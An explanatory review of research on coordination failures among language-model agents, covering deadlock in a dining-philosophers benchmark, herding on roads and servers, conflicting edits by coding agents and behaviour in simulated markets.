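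Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a game with ten levers to explain how such private conventions form. Two players each pull a lever without talking. If both pull the same one, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing. In self-play, the first lever that both copies of an agent happen to pull brings a reward, so both pull it more often, and soon they always do. Another pair settles on a different lever, also by chance. If a player from one pair meets a player from another, they match about one time in nine.

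Other-play randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers during training, so the agents can't rely on agreeing to pull a particular one of them. They learn to pull the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, and score 0.9 even with a partner they haven't trained with. Strouse and colleagues (2021) instead trained an *Overcooked* agent with many partners of varying skill. It scored higher with people than self-play agents did.

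Language-model agents usually have not practised a task together, so they have no convention of their own for it. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they have the same information.

### Matching and differing

To avoid a collision, agents sometimes need to make the same choice, like two people passing in a corridor, and sometimes different choices, like two robots at a doorway. In April 2026, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues tested both abilities in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by asking 16 language models and a group of people to name things such as a letter or a city.

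When rewarded for giving the same answer as another player, copies of a model matched 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When rewarded for giving a different answer, the copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, but people only 3.5 per cent. The models often wrote that they should pick something obscure, and evidently the copies often picked the same obscure thing. Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy made little difference on average.

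### Five philosophers and five forks

The *dining philosophers* problem is a classic test for deadlock. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left and hold on to it, nobody can eat.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave every seat to a copy of the same model. At each step, a copy could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down its forks or wait. The copies could not talk, but their instructions told them to avoid deadlock. The table shows how often they deadlocked in February 2026. Each figure is based on 20 or 30 runs.

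| Model | All act at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

No model clearly beat random choice when all the players acted at once. Randomness helps here because it can break the symmetry between players. Five identical players that always reach for the left fork first deadlock every time, but if each tosses a coin to choose its first fork, they deadlock immediately only when all the coins agree, which happens one time in 16. The same kind of symmetry causes deadlock between robots that meet head-on.

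Claude's failures when taking turns look more like freezing. In those runs, its copies spent about 36 per cent of their actions waiting and usually ran out of time.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all the copies acting at once.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
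| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait now and then | 0% | 0.28 |
| Assigned order of forks | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages probably fails because everyone writes at the same time. If all five announce that they will take the left fork, they learn about the clash but have no time to settle who should change. The assigned order worked best, with even-numbered philosophers taking the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Like the address rule in TCAS, it breaks the symmetry without discussion. But with only 20 runs for most remedies, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent.

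A second paper by the same researchers, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), tested newer models in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10 per cent of 30 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 53 per cent. The players took turns in random order and the runs were much shorter, so these figures do not show whether the models had improved.

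Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in 17 per cent of runs, but its philosophers never ate. It still averaged a score of 0.83, close to Claude's 0.87, because the scoring gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals. The outcome resembles freezing, and the scoring rewarded it, as would any safety measure that ignores progress.

### Two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied repeated choices. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini commuted every day on one of two identical roads. If *n* of the *N* drivers chose a road, it took them

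20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes

so an even split gave everyone a journey of 60 minutes. Each agent knew its own travel times for the last five days. The researchers ran each version of the game ten times, for 60 days each.

Without a traffic report, 99 per cent of the agents changed roads each morning, and the average journey took 96 minutes. In one run, the split went from 29–21 to 2–48 overnight. This result resembles the oscillation of robots that use velocity obstacles more closely than any other here. The cause is probably similar, since each agent reacts to yesterday's traffic as if the others would not.

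A daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded cut the average travel time to 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch. About 96 per cent of the agents stayed on one road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With a 47–3 split, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes but would have needed only 26 if it alone had switched. None of the ten groups broke out of this pattern, even after 100 days.

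The agents that avoided the open road apparently predicted how others would react, but they were wrong because nearly all of them made the same prediction and stayed put. Their behavior only superficially resembles that of a frozen robot, which ignores how people will react to it.

Other models reacted less strongly. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, it averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But in September 2026 the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road in all ten runs, five with the warning and five with the tip alone. It never got stuck with reasoning turned off.

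Twelve groups of 20 people did much better, averaging about 62 minutes whether they received the tip and warning or just the previous day's travel times. Some people consistently took the road that had been emptier and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the traffic balanced.

In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. The people benefited from the agents' predictability, a little like pedestrians who step out in front of a car that always brakes. Unlike those pedestrians, who delay the car, the people also shortened the agents' journeys by taking the emptier road. When all 20 drivers were agents, journeys took about 96 minutes.

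### Two servers

The same researchers tested newer models in November 2026. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each have one job left and one last chance to submit it. Server A can take six jobs and server B two. A had been out of service, but all the agents have just seen evidence that it works again. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

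min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

The best possible total is eight. If all nine agents choose A, they complete six. If each agent independently chose A with a probability of 74 per cent, they would complete 7.4 on average.

In 24 groups per model, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed six jobs in every group, and GPT-6 Luna averaged 6.04. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 4.88 because it sent too many jobs to the smaller server. Strong recent models therefore still fail at this kind of coordination.

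An agent that joined the other eight at A had a two-in-three chance of success, but it would have been certain to succeed at B. The rush to A therefore looks like aggression but differs from it, because an aggressive agent gains something by pushing. The agents were not told how many jobs remained, but telling them did not solve the problem for Haiku or Luna.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for. When the numbers within a group differed, Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents had the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12, because whole groups sometimes moved to B together. Haiku kept choosing A regardless of the numbers.

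Explicit roles helped Haiku. When a rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to server B and the rest to server A, Haiku and Sol both averaged 7.46. But a rule that assigned only the agents with low numbers lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the unassigned agents also went to B.

Agents oscillated between servers in a version without a server failure, in which 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 first chose server A, which accepted six jobs. The ten rejected agents all moved to server B, which accepted two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups.

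### Does mixing models help?

Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models made the same choice less often than pairs of copies. Mixing models therefore helps at a doorway, where copies can fail by both going or both waiting, but hurts in a corridor, where both agents must keep to their right or both to their left.

Even where differences between agents would help, combining models from different families may not add enough of them. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) tested such mixed teams in hiring, peer review and programming, and concluded that models from different families share many of the same blind spots.

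*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (March 2026) found that diversity among models increased overload when resources were scarce. To see how this can happen, suppose ten agents each request a resource half of the time. If they always act together, they overload it in half of all rounds, whether it can serve two agents or eight. If they act independently, they overload it in about 95 per cent of rounds when it can serve two, but in only 1 per cent when it can serve eight. Diversity spreads demand across rounds, which doesn't help when average demand already exceeds capacity.

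### Pushing and holding back

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (February 2026) studied groups of three or four agents that repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. It sorted 154 agents from 43 runs by behaviour. Nearly half requested the resource in about 85 per cent of rounds and were rarely served because they kept overloading it together. A quarter requested it in only 20 per cent of rounds, and their longest waits between successes averaged 74 rounds.

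The first group resembles aggressive robots and the second frozen ones, but much of the difference came from personalities the researchers wrote into the agents' instructions. When three agents competed for one place, those described as optimistic overloaded the resource in 89 per cent of rounds, while those described as cautious did so in 25 per cent. Random choice would have overloaded it in 26 per cent.

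Overload occurred in 72.5 per cent of rounds with larger models, compared with 53.8 per cent with smaller ones. But the runs also differed in other ways, and some of the larger models were as old as GPT-4 Turbo, so this is weak evidence about whether more capable models coordinate worse.

*Sanzaru* (October 2026), a test of teamwork with incomplete information, describes two similar errors that do not depend on a personality. They are *hesitation*, in which an agent has the correct instruction but asks again instead of acting, and *impatience*, in which it acts before any answer exists.

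### Coding agents on the same files

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave pairs of AI agents 652 coding tasks in which their edits could conflict. Each agent had to add its own feature to a shared program, working on a separate copy, and could message the other at any time. A task succeeded if the combined code passed the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features.

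Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines, then wrote code that did not work together. Pairs that began by sharing a plan had conflicting edits in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for other pairs. Some successful pairs divided the work, and this worked best when both agents confirmed the division.

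On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell as the number of agents increased, from 68.6 per cent with two to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

The researchers also read 50 failures. In 42 per cent of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. The second agent resembles a robot that uses an independent prediction, because it plans without accounting for its partner's actions. The resemblance to a physical collision is looser, since developers can usually repair conflicting code before anyone uses it.

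*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) examines a less visible kind of conflict, in which changes made by different agents work separately but cause errors when combined. For example, one agent might make a shop's website faster by storing copies of recent prices, while another adds a tool that changes many prices at once. If the tool doesn't update the stored copies, the website can show old prices.

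A September 2026 experiment tested GPT-5.5 on tasks built to contain hidden conflicts between two agents' code changes. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. A message describing the other agent's finished change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. In practice, agents would rarely have such a complete message, because the other agent would still be making its change.

These failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary programming. Xia and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks from the history of a real software project and found only one such conflict in 834 runs. The project's developers may already have removed most conflicts during review, so the true rate for agents working in parallel is unknown.

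Communication also helped only partly in other team tests. In *CoCoBench* (August 2026), agents planning separately succeeded in 36.7 per cent of tasks without messages and 39.6 per cent with them, while a single planner that saw everything succeeded in 48.0 per cent. As teams grew, performance fell less sharply for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 than for weaker models. In *AgentWorld* (September 2026), adding a coordinator that read every message raised the success rate from 52 to 60 per cent. The remaining failures suggest that long-term planning was difficult even with good communication.

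### Markets with many agents

In a *double auction*, buyers and sellers both post prices and trade when their offers meet. When people trade this way, prices usually settle close to the level where supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (September 2026) found that prices settled less well at that level when the traders were language-model agents. Prices can miss that level without swinging back and forth, so this result does not by itself show oscillation. Traders also have opposed interests, unlike two robots trying to pass each other.

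Larger simulated markets can reveal failures that a single trade would not. *Magentic Marketplace* (October 2025) reported that differences between models grew as its market became more complex, and that some models were easier to manipulate than others. *BazaarBench* (October 2026) runs 100 trading agents for 30 simulated days. It can then replace 20 of them with another model, keeping their inventories and histories, to show how newcomers affect a running market.

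### Long deployments, real stakes and learning

*BazaarBench* runs for 360 steps over 30 simulated days, which is long for these experiments. The road game ran for at most 100 rounds, the server agents had at most four rounds, and the fork players had at most 30 steps. The agents also had no real stake in the outcome. People in the road experiment could earn a bonus of up to £2 for short journeys, but for the agents, lost time only appeared as a number in the next day's instructions.

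Most of these agents do not learn the way the *Overcooked* agents did. They may see recent results, but the model stays the same. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (February 2026) simulated one form of long-term change by letting successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. Selfish strategies took over in every game in groups of 64, and those groups did poorly, but cooperative strategies stayed common in two of the games in groups of four. This process is closer to users switching to whichever assistant serves them best than to agents learning from one another.

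In the mixed road groups, the people adapted to the agents, but the agents kept avoiding the same road. A company whose agents took 80 minutes while people took 44 would probably retrain them. If the retrained agents moved to the emptier road, the people would have to adapt again, which would be another policy-induced shift.
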